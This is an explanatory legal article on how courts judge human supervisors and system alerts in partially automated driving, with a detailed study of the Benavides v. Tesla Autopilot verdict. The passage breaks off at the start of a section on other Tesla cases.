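# Legal adequacy of human supervision and system alerts in partially autonomous systems

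## How the law judges a human supervisor and a warning

A partially autonomous system does part of a task by itself while a person monitors it, approves its output or stands ready to take over. A familiar example is a car that steers and brakes itself on a motorway. Airliners, refineries and trading desks have worked this way for decades, and some companies now have a human review the decisions that software makes about people. The general word for the person in this role is supervisor, whether they are a driver, safety driver, pilot, plant operator, trader or reviewer.

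When a partially autonomous system causes harm, the dispute is usually over whether the supervisor was watching, and whether the people who built or deployed the system gave the supervisor poor alerts or a job that nobody could do well. Courts have mostly settled these disputes with rules of negligence, product liability and criminal law that are much older than these systems, though some countries have added statutes for automated cars.

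### Who is driving

The vocabulary for sharing a task with a machine is most developed for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International, defines the terms and grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Most of the legal problems arise at Levels 2 and 3.

At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, while the driver watches for objects and events, responds to them, and supervises the system throughout. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the seat need only respond when it issues a request to take over. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the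 person must be available. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". PAVE's consumer handout *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* (2026) counts a Level 2 user as driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

SAE explains the difference between the two levels with a fire alarm. A person can notice an alarm ringing without having monitored it, and a Level 3 user only needs to be receptive in the same way. In one of the standard's examples, a radar sensor fails and the car issues a request to intervene, then slows but keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets ready. Some failures come with no request. The Level 3 user must still respond if a tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, but isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

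Describing a system requires both its level of automation and its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions in which its designers intend it to work, such as motorways in fair weather. Under the SAE scheme, a Level 3 system prevents its own use outside this domain, but a Level 2 system can leave the choice of road to the driver. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida suit over a fatal crash, the lack of such a restriction was one of the plaintiffs' main criticisms.

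An SAE driving automation level is evidence of what the supervisor had to do, but of little else. The manufacturer assigns the level, which describes the role the design gives the person, so a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. SAE International calls its standard descriptive rather than normative, and cautions that words like "driver" and "operate" may have other meanings in law.

### Kinds of alert

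People tend to call everything a system displays or sounds a "warning". The cases make more sense with five things kept apart.

| Kind | What sets it off | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Advance instruction | Purchase, training, first use or activation | How and where to use the system |
| Inattention reminder | Signs that the supervisor is not attending | Pay attention, whether or not a hazard is present |
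| Hazard warning | Detection of a particular danger | What the danger is, or at least that one exists |
| Takeover request | An approaching limit or a failure of the system | Resume control |
| Lockout | Reminders that the supervisor has ignored | The system will not operate for a period |

Inattention reminders depend on a driver monitoring system, the sensors and software that estimate whether a driver is attentive. Some cars measure the turning force of hands on the steering wheel, and others point a camera at the driver's eyes. Either way, the reminder carries no information about the road. A log of repeated chimes therefore proves that the car reminded the driver to pay attention, but not that it gave any warning of the lorry ahead.

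SAE calls a takeover request a "request to intervene", while UN and UK rules use the term "transition demand". The request is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. A lockout is hardly an alert, but unlike the others, it works on a person who has stopped paying attention to alerts.

### The supervisor's duty

Negligence law measures conduct against that of an imagined reasonable person. Under the classic definition, from the 1856 English judgment *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks*, negligence is failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable person would not. According to *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025), a claimant usually has to establish harm, a duty of care the defendant owed the victim, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the harm.

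Disputes about a human supervisor's liability are mostly about breach of duty. The standard is objective, so an honest belief that the car would stop is no defence if a reasonable driver would not have relied on it. Courts compare a professional with a competent member of the same profession, so a pilot or a paid safety driver is expected to have skills that an ordinary motorist does not need. The supervisor's role also matters, since reading a message for five seconds is hard to defend at Level 2 but may be proper at Level 3. Even at Level 2, the driver does not have to watch the road without a break; SAE accepts that drivers look away briefly to tune a radio or change the cabin temperature.

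### The maker's duty: design

Claims against a manufacturer can also allege negligence, but in the United States they more often rest on strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. In *Michael v. FCA US LLC* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona explained that strict liability depends on the quality of the product, whereas a negligent design claim depends on whether the maker acted unreasonably given the foreseeable risk.

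A design defect is a fault in a product's plan that makes the product unreasonably dangerous even when the factory builds it exactly as planned. American courts use two tests for design defects. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the pretrial ruling in *Benavides* by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, includes Florida's versions of these tests.

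Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in any way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Washington State uses both tests, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington explains in *Djemil v. Tesla, Inc.* (2023).

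Under the risk-utility test, a claimant needs engineers who can point to a better design, perhaps a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or software that will not start on the wrong kind of road. Under the consumer-expectations test, the product's name and advertising matter more because they shape what buyers expect. Some Florida appeal courts had begun to require claimants to show an alternative design in every case, but the Supreme Court of Florida refused to follow them in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), an asbestos case. The court's *In Re: Standard Jury Instructions in Civil Cases* (2020) accordingly lets a claimant prove a defect under either test.

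Under the consumer expectations test, though, a plaintiff must show more than surprise at what a machine did. In *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a two-year-old climbed into a parked car with the key fob inside and drove it into his mother. She relied on that test alone and lost in the California Court of Appeal. According to Axelrad (2026), the court held that she had not shown the car fell below the minimal safety assumptions that ordinary consumers commonly share.

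A maker cannot defeat every claim by showing that the user broke the instructions, because both tests include risks from misuse the maker could have foreseen. The SAE standard describes user monitoring as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance through complacency, so a carmaker would struggle to argue that inattention was unforeseeable. But Florida law does not make a manufacturer liable for every foreseeable accident or require the safest possible design. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's instructions, jurors must also judge a design by the technical knowledge available when the maker built the product, not when the injury happened.

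The other rule, on causation, requires the claimant to show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. Florida does not require the defect to be the only cause, or even the main one. A supervisor's inattention therefore does not automatically clear the manufacturer, since a better design might have reduced that inattention.

### The maker's duty: warnings

Failure to warn is a separate claim that the product lacked adequate instructions or warnings about its risks. It can succeed even if the product's design is otherwise sound. Florida courts ask whether the warning was accurate, clear and unambiguous, and whether it was forceful enough to make a reasonable person take care in proportion to the danger.

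A warning's content matters first. Under Florida law, a text that tells the user what to do but not what may happen otherwise is an instruction rather than a warning. "Keep your hands on the wheel" is therefore inadequate as a warning, but adding that a collision could kill someone fixes the problem, at least in the wording.

The location and delivery of a warning also affect whether it is adequate. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida weighs factors including how dangerous the product is, how burdensome a warning would be, and how likely the warning is to reach foreseeable users. A user who never read a warning normally cannot challenge its wording, because better wording would have changed nothing. The exception is when the warning went unread through the maker's fault, for instance because it was too hard to find.

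Manufacturers also have a strong defence in the rule that they need not warn of a danger that is obvious, commonly known, or already understood by the particular user. A danger is obvious if a reasonable person would see it, whatever the particular user knew. Much depends on how a court describes the danger. Every driver knows that not looking at the road is dangerous, but it is much less clear that every driver knows when a system that has braked correctly for months will fail to brake.

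### Dividing the blame

Comparative fault divides responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage. Suppose a partially automated car hits a pedestrian, causing $1 million in losses, and a jury puts 70% of the fault on the driver and 30% on the carmaker. If each party pays only its own share, the pedestrian can collect $300,000 from the carmaker and has to pursue the driver or the driver's insurer for the other $700,000. Some states instead let a victim recover the whole sum from one defendant, which matters when the driver has little money.

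If the driver also suffers $1 million in losses and sues the carmaker, and the jury divides fault the same way, the driver receives $300,000 in a state with "pure" comparative fault. In most states the driver receives nothing, because the law there bars claimants who bear most of the fault. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot killed the driver, and that under the *Benavides* jury's split a driver would have collected nothing in most states.

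In Florida, a claimant's negligence reduces a strict-liability award unless it consists only of failing to discover a defect or to guard against its possible existence. That exception makes more sense for someone using a ladder than for a supervisor, whose whole job is to guard against the system's failures.

The law sets stricter requirements for punishment than for compensation. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that negligence is more likely than not. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious offences, usually worse conduct. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states have drawn, requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care even for criminal negligence, and recklessness also requires conscious disregard of the risk. British traffic law has a lower threshold. Driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver is an offence,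 and driving far below it is the more serious offence of dangerous driving. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, also have a high threshold. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so the evidence in a case against a company tends to concern what its managers knew and chose to ignore.

### Courts, regulators and investigators

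Courts consider these systems one case at a time, after someone has sued or a prosecutor has brought charges. As a defect regulator, NHTSA can investigate a suspected safety defect across a whole fleet without waiting for a lawsuit. It can also seek a recall, which for software may be an over-the-air update.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds the probable causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but nobody has to follow them. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers limit automated control to the conditions they had designed it for. Federal law keeps the Board's accident reports out of evidence in suits for damages, but its views can still come up in these cases. The *Benavides* plaintiffs cited the 2017 recommendation as a sign that a safer design was feasible.

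Approval authorities act before a product reaches the market. Aviation regulators certify aircraft and their autopilots, and European authorities approve car models. In the United States, carmakers instead certify their own cars against federal standards. Approval does not settle liability afterwards. In Florida, compliance with government safety rules gives the maker only a presumption in its favour, which the claimant can rebut.

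Financial regulators, such as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, fine firms for weak systems and controls without having to show that a customer lost money. So the same weak alert might lead to a fine for a bank, a recall for a carmaker, or, after a crash, a non-binding recommendation to an airline.

### What people can and cannot supervise

All of these bodies must judge how well a person can monitor a machine, and three problems recur. Automation complacency occurs when a person who has come to rely on a usually dependable system monitors it less. The safety blog Safe Autonomy argues that this sets in among drivers once the car takes over the steering. Loss of vigilance occurs when attention fades because little happens for a long time, and it can affect even someone who does not trust the machine at all. Alarm overload is the opposite condition, in which a person receives more alerts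 than they can read, rank and act on in the time available.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard account of why these problems come with automation. It begins with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the job of monitoring the automated ones.

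Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, so alarms have to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without taking them in, just as a driver can nudge the steering wheel to silence a chime without paying attention to the road. Operators may also be unable to judge whether the computer's decisions are right, since the plant installed it because it makes certain decisions better than they do.

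Taking over is harder still, because manual skill decays without use and an operator needs time to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to gain that understanding. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time to prepare, and something has already gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual. Adding alarms does not simply solve the problem, since a mass of flashing red lights "will confuse rather than help". Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

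Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks, and did not discuss liability. The argument still matters to lawyers because it implies that lapses of attention are foreseeable, which hurts a manufacturer whose safety case depends on constant watching. But it does not excuse every supervisor. Unlike a plant operator, who usually has to work with what the employer has installed, a motorist can choose not to switch the system on.

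*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology. One of the main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, were misled, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error.

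Formal rules can also push blame toward the human supervisor. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does. Elish reads certification standards as treating an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take control, which leaves only the pilot to blame if the handover then goes badly.

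Elish does not claim that operators are blameless, and accepts that those at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. The pattern also does not always appear. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed after months of inquiry, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. The article covers public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, though Elish suspects that these perceptions influence official reports and may discourage injured people from using their rights. Later experiments have tested how far people blame the nearest human. In court, the division of blame depends largely on the kind of case. A civil jury can, for example, assign 40% of the fault to the operator and 60% to the designer, but a criminal jury can only convict or acquit the operator, and a designer who has not been charged receives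 no part of the sentence.

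## Benavides v. Tesla: fault divided between the driver and the carmaker

On 1 August 2025, a civil jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver of a Tesla Model S and 33% to Tesla, and also ordered the company to pay punitive damages. According to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, this was the first verdict to find Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driving system, defective. The crash is useful to study in detail because the car logged its alerts and the driver admitted most of what he had done wrong.

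In June 2025, before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida reviewed the evidence to decide which claims a jury should hear. The plaintiffs were Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured in the crash, and the estate of Naibel Benavides Leon, who was killed. At this stage, a judge must read disputed evidence in favour of the party whose claims could be dismissed, so Bloom decided only what a jury could reasonably believe on those points.

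### The last drive, alert by alert

George McGee bought the car in early 2019 and had it for about three months. He made the 100-mile trip from Boca Raton to Key Largo two or three times a week and had Autopilot on for 84% to 91% of his driving time. Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed speed and the distance to the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The car also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

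The driver monitoring system measured the turning force of hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, the car gave visual and audible reminders, including a large red image with an instruction to take over immediately and a chime that grew more insistent. After three warnings, the system locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout".

McGee got around the lockout for "the rest of the drive" by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. This took him an average of two and a half minutes after a strikeout, according to the log. In three months he collected 23 strikeouts, about one per commute and many of them less than ten minutes apart, along with a warning for inattention roughly every ten miles. Tesla had all of this in its data but gave him no extra training and imposed no serious restriction.

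On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was driving on Card Sound Road, a few miles from home. The road is rural, with two lanes, no central divider and almost no lighting, and it ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Cruise control was limited to 45 mph on roads of this kind, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autosteer kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

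| Time before impact | What happened | Kind of alert |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the drive | One strikeout and five audible warnings | Lockout and inattention reminders |
| 66 seconds | A visual notice that cruise control would not brake | Closest to a takeover request |
| Last 20 seconds | The sensor detected hands on the wheel | None |
| Final approach | The car detected a stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe | None |
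| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot aborted without giving a cause, and showed a visual alert | Takeover request |

The Model S went through the junction and hit the side of the Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and Angulo. At the time, one more audible alert would have locked McGee out of Autopilot again.

Bloom's order is slightly inconsistent about the last minute. According to one footnote, McGee received no alert in the 66 seconds after the cruise-control notice, but another footnote records the visual alert at 1.65 seconds as undisputed. The order probably means that McGee received no alert until Autopilot aborted. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. That count starts about nine seconds before the cruise-control notice, so it fits the court's version if the other alerts came in those nine seconds.

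The reminders did not activate because McGee had a hand on the wheel. He was reaching for a phone with the other hand and looking at the floor, but the sensor could not distinguish this from attentive driving. The cruise-control notice, which appears when a driver has overridden cruise control for six seconds, concerns only cruise control's braking. A driver could not have learned from it whether emergency braking still worked, which the two sides' lawyers were still disputing six years later.

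The car also gave no hazard warning. Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, found from the car's video that the car had detected the stop sign 61 metres ahead. Tesla's reconstruction put the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign. At 62 mph, a warning when the car detected the sign would have given McGee a little under four seconds. That isn't long for someone with his head down, but it is more than twice what he got when Autopilot aborted. The plaintiffs' other main expert, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, thought a warning at that point would have left enough time to avoid the crash or at least to hit the Tahoe much more slowly.

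### What the driver admitted

McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," and told police that he had dropped his phone, looked down and run the stop sign. He later testified that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he remained responsible for driving safely when it was on, and that he, not the car, had to react to a stop sign or a flashing red light. He knew the car would not stop for either. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

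These admissions settle the question of his own negligence. They also hurt the plaintiffs' case against Tesla, which depended partly on showing that Autopilot had misled him. He knew this stop sign from his regular commute, and according to Tesla he agreed that the car had only ever stopped there because he braked.

A driver can know that driving is his job and still be wrong about what the system will do if he fails at it. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and that he expected it, mistakenly, to stop for a parked vehicle. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but believes the first mate can step in.

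It is harder to say how much of this McGee had in mind when he reached for the phone. Cummings believed he felt free to pick it up because he thought the car would make up for his inattention, but McGee did not testify to that, and he had an obvious interest in sharing the blame.

### Three alleged defects

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads like Card Sound Road. In the owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads and told drivers not to use it where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. The road had cyclists, pedestrians and cross traffic, but Tesla let drivers switch Autosteer on there.

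Moore argued that the fix required no new technology. The car's GPS could already identify the class of road, its curves and its speed limit, and the software had a state in which Autosteer was "unavailable". One of Tesla's experts acknowledged that the company could have restricted the system. Tesla replied that under SAE guidance the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use it. Bloom noted that Tesla did not leave that decision entirely to the driver, since Autopilot would not run with a door open, a seat belt unfastened or the headlights off. She also held that compliance with industry standards is evidence that a design is sound but does not prove it.

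The second alleged defect was the driver monitoring. Cummings argued that a camera aimed at the driver's face would have detected McGee's inattention sooner than a sensor in the wheel, and cited the National Transportation Safety Board's view that steering force is a "poor surrogate" for engagement. Tesla objected that any delay in the reminders was irrelevant because McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. Bloom responded that the plaintiffs were complaining about exactly this situation, in which a driver has his hands on the wheel but his eyes on the floor.

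Moore also criticized the strikeout and proposed that each one should disable Autopilot for a week. Tesla replied that a week's suspension after every strikeout would have changed the timing of all McGee's later ones, so nobody could say whether he would have been suspended on 25 April. Bloom called this persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. In her view, McGee would either have paid more attention to avoid losing a feature he plainly valued, or have carried on as before and been much more likely to be suspended that night.

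That reasoning still assumes that McGee would have left the phone on the floor if he had been driving without Autopilot. Moore's evidence that suspensions change behaviour was also thin. He relied on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study. Bloom agreed with Tesla that the conversations were not an empirical study, but let him rely on them as professional experience. It helped Moore that Tesla had since adopted its own suspension policy as part of a 2023 recall of Autopilot. Bloom doubted that the company had done so without considering whether it would make drivers safer.

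The third alleged defect was that the car detected the obstacles but neither warned nor braked. This was the plaintiffs' weakest theory on engineering grounds. Moore never concluded that emergency braking should have triggered, and he accepted that the darkness, the speed and the angle of the Tahoe probably explained why it hadn't. Neither expert could name another car that would have stopped.

The theory survived because Florida's consumer-expectations test does not require a claimant to show a better design. It was enough that a jury might find that an ordinary buyer would expect a warning from a car that had detected a parked vehicle. Tesla said its software was not built to react to such objects, and Bloom answered that this was the design the plaintiffs were calling defective.

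Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year to see whether their collision warnings and emergency braking would have done any better. Bloom excluded the first round of tests, in which the cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph in daylight, because it had too little in common with the crash. She let the jury see the later rounds, run at night and at about 60 mph towards the side of a parked vehicle. Harrington had left the test cars' driver-assistance systems off, which made the comparison fair only if McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, and the parties disputed whether he had.

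Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. She also dismissed a negligent misrepresentation claim because Benavides Leon and Angulo had not themselves relied on anything Tesla said. Moore could not testify that Tesla trained its customers too little, or that releasing Autosteer as "beta" software was dangerous, because he had not explained his grounds for either opinion.

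### Warnings that the driver never read

The main dispute in the failure-to-warn claim was how to define the danger. Tesla described it as driving without watching the road, which every licensed driver understands. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described it as relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and held that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious.

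Much of the evidence for this came from Tesla's publicity. Tesla told viewers in a 2016 commercial that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had claimed that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks, but that didn't matter because the test was based on the reasonable person. Bloom also cited a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. She called that number significant, though it was about 7% of the drivers surveyed.

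The messages on the car's screen did not help Tesla much. They told drivers to be ready to take over but mentioned no consequences, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions than to warnings.

The owner's manual gave a far better warning. It said that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph, and that depending on it to avoid a collision could result in serious injury or death. That warning fit this crash very closely, but McGee had never opened the manual, which would normally have ended the claim. Bloom let the claim go to trial because the manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings thought it was hard to access.

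The manual's format seems unlikely to be why McGee hadn't read it, since Tesla pointed out after the trial that he had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either. The plaintiffs had a better argument that the alerts he did receive were too weak to keep a driver attentive. He got a reminder every ten miles and a strikeout on nearly every trip, and they had plainly not worked.

### Causation and recklessness

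Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash, and the plaintiffs' experts had conceded several points that supported this. Moore accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it. Cummings said it would be speculative to claim that McGee would have left his phone alone. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash.

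None of this defeated the plaintiffs' case, because a defect need not be the only cause of a harm. Bloom found enough evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have been paying more attention without it. The inference about McGee is reasonable, but no experiment could confirm what he would have done in a different car.

The Florida standard for punitive damages against a carmaker is a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". After an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 2017 that six companies, including Tesla, confine such systems to their intended conditions. Tesla did not reply, and said that NHTSA had later rejected the Board's advice. Bloom held that a jury could still find recklessness, because Tesla had been warned about the danger, had the means to deal with it and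 chose not to. A Florida appeal court had rejected punitive damages in a similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*, months earlier, but Bloom considered the evidence in *Benavides* stronger.

### The verdict and the cap

The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla owed only its own share:

33% × $129 million = $42.57 million

The $200 million in punitive damages brought the total to $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million. Law360 reported the verdict as $329 million, which is the punitive award plus the whole $129 million, before subtracting McGee's share. That share comes to $86.43 million, and the plaintiffs cannot collect it from Tesla. (The company's own figure for its share is slightly lower, at $42.3 million.)

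Florida also caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, so the cap depends on which compensatory figure is used. The jury found that the victims had suffered $129 million in harm, but Tesla has to pay only $42.57 million of it. In its motion, Tesla argued that the cap should be calculated from the smaller sum. It also argued that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages further, to no more than $42.57 million.

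| Basis for the limit | Most that the jury could award in punitive damages | What Tesla would owe in total |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the full damages | $387 million | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |

The $200 million award is well below the highest limit but exceeds the middle one by about $72 million. The argument for the full sum is that another party's share of the blame did not reduce the victims' injuries. The argument for the reduced sum is that $42.57 million is the only compensation the court has ordered Tesla to pay.

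Tesla's reading has the odd effect of lowering the cap on punitive damages as the jury assigns more fault to the human supervisor, however badly the manufacturer behaved. With $129 million in compensatory damages, Tesla would have had to bear about 52% of the fault for a $200 million punitive award to fit under the cap.

Tesla also thought the compensatory damages were too high, noting that the plaintiffs had asked for only $54 million for Angulo. It wanted the total cut to $69 million, which would have reduced its share to about $23 million.

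### Tesla's case

Tesla blamed the crash on a driver who, it said, had ignored or overridden every safety feature in his car. It argued that manufacturers do not have to warn people that speeding through a stop sign in the dark while looking for a phone is dangerous. It cited Florida cases in which courts had found it obvious that people should not take intoxicating drugs before driving or release the emergency brake while the engine is running. Tesla called the complaint that the screen messages mentioned no consequences a demand for a warning to obey the warnings.

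Tesla's argument about the accelerator is harder to dismiss. McGee was pressing the pedal, and Tesla said that no ordinary buyer would expect a car to brake while the driver was doing that. He had a hand on the wheel and a foot on the pedal for at least the last 20 seconds, or more than a third of a mile, so by Tesla's account he was the one driving.

Tesla's other main defence was the state of the art in 2019, by which Florida jurors had to judge the design. Tesla argued that if the Model S was defective, so was nearly every comparable car then on sale. By its count, more than 70 models offered driver assistance, and only four of them used a camera to watch the driver. Only the Cadillac CT6 restricted the assistance to particular roads, and it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Tesla's cars did not. Emergency braking systems of the period were built to stop a car from hitting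 the back of another in the same lane, but the Tahoe was side-on and beyond the end of the road.

Tesla also raised the problem of false alarms. It said that the car had detected the Tahoe in "shadow mode", in which software gathers data for future features but cannot brake or steer. If Tesla had connected those detections to the brakes, the car would sometimes have stopped for things that weren't there, and the vehicle behind might have hit it. Drivers also learn to ignore warnings when false alarms are frequent. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs' experts never disputed this.

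Finally, Tesla argued that the verdict would make roads more dangerous. It said that almost any safety feature, including seat belts, may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting everyone else. If juries can punish a company for what those few do, Tesla argued, companies will hold back new features, and people those features would have saved will die. Tesla thought engineers and safety regulators should oversee reasonable design choices.

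Tesla also complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had inflamed the jury with Musk's predictions, unrelated crashes and accusations that it had hidden data. It argued that it was entitled to a new trial if the evidence failed on any one of the plaintiffs' theories, because nobody could tell which of them the jury had accepted. If that is right, the verdict does not establish that the system was inadequate because of its wheel sensor, its Park reset or its lack of a hazard warning, since the jury may have relied on any of these or none.

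Tesla's supporters have focused on the damages and the wider effects. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), Jay DeSanto, counsel for the free-market legal group, argues that the punitive award has "no legal basis" because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But how much a company contributed to a crash and how badly it behaved are separate questions, and a jury can find a party grossly negligent even if it bears only a third of the fault.

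Three other groups, representing tort reformers, insurers and technology companies, joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. They want the appeal court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", according to the summary in the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

### The plaintiffs' replies and the appeal

The plaintiffs had answered many of these points before the trial. They argued that McGee's carelessness did not excuse Tesla, because manufacturers have to guard against foreseeable carelessness and federal investigators had told Tesla that Autopilot made drivers complacent. They denied asking for a perfect car, arguing that Tesla "easily could have made a far less deadly one".

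They pointed out that Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the accelerator up to 20% of the way, and that McGee never pressed it further. Tesla accepted both facts. So the car was still steering itself towards the junction, whatever had happened to the braking, and it is too simple to say that McGee alone was driving.

They answered the argument from industry practice by citing the Cadillac and the Board's recommendation. One model out of 70 is weak evidence of what buyers expected in 2019, but it is much better evidence of what was possible, which is the issue in the state-of-the-art defence.

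The plaintiffs replied to the claim that the danger was obvious by saying that Tesla had spent years telling the public otherwise, starting with the name Autopilot. They also accused the company of leaving the system unrestricted so that it could keep collecting data from its customers' driving. Tesla's motion partly supports this accusation. One of Tesla's arguments against restricting Autopilot to certain roads is that it would have gathered less data for future improvements, though it presents that data collection as a benefit to safety.

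The arguments about false alarms and innovation are strongest against the third alleged defect, because braking for objects outside the lane was a hard technical problem in 2019 and a careless solution could have killed people. They are much weaker against the strikeout claim. A lockout that continued after the driver shifted into Park would not have caused any false hazard warnings or required any advance in sensing. The concern about drivers tuning out alerts even favours the plaintiffs here, because McGee had already tuned out his reminders and a longer lockout does not depend on the driver's attention.

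Tesla had told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. According to Electrek, Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Two months earlier, Tesla had argued that talk of a cover-up had unfairly prejudiced the jury and that Bloom had found no bad faith.

Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026. She ruled that the trial evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. She did not apply the lower cap that Tesla wanted, which left the full $200 million in place.

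Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's coalition filed their briefs on 9 July 2026, and Electrek reports that state attorneys general have also filed on punitive damages. The Chamber still listed the case as pending in early August 2026. The appeal judges could leave the 33% fault finding in place and still reduce the punitive award, which is more than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay.

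## Other Tesla cases: when courts found the warnings sufficient

Before it lost in Miami, Tesla won two jury trials in California and a Florida appeal over punitive damages. Its warnings to drivers were a major reason it won the appeal and one of the trials. In the other trial, the jury did not have to decide any question about warnings.

### The Banner appeal

Jeremy Banner was driving his Tesla Model 3 to work in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019 when a lorry pulled out of a farm's access road to cross the highway, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the collision and set the cruise control to 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit. For the last eight seconds, or roughly 250 metres, the car detected no input on the steering wheel, brake or accelerator.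 Autopilot stayed on but did not brake. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed Banner instantly.

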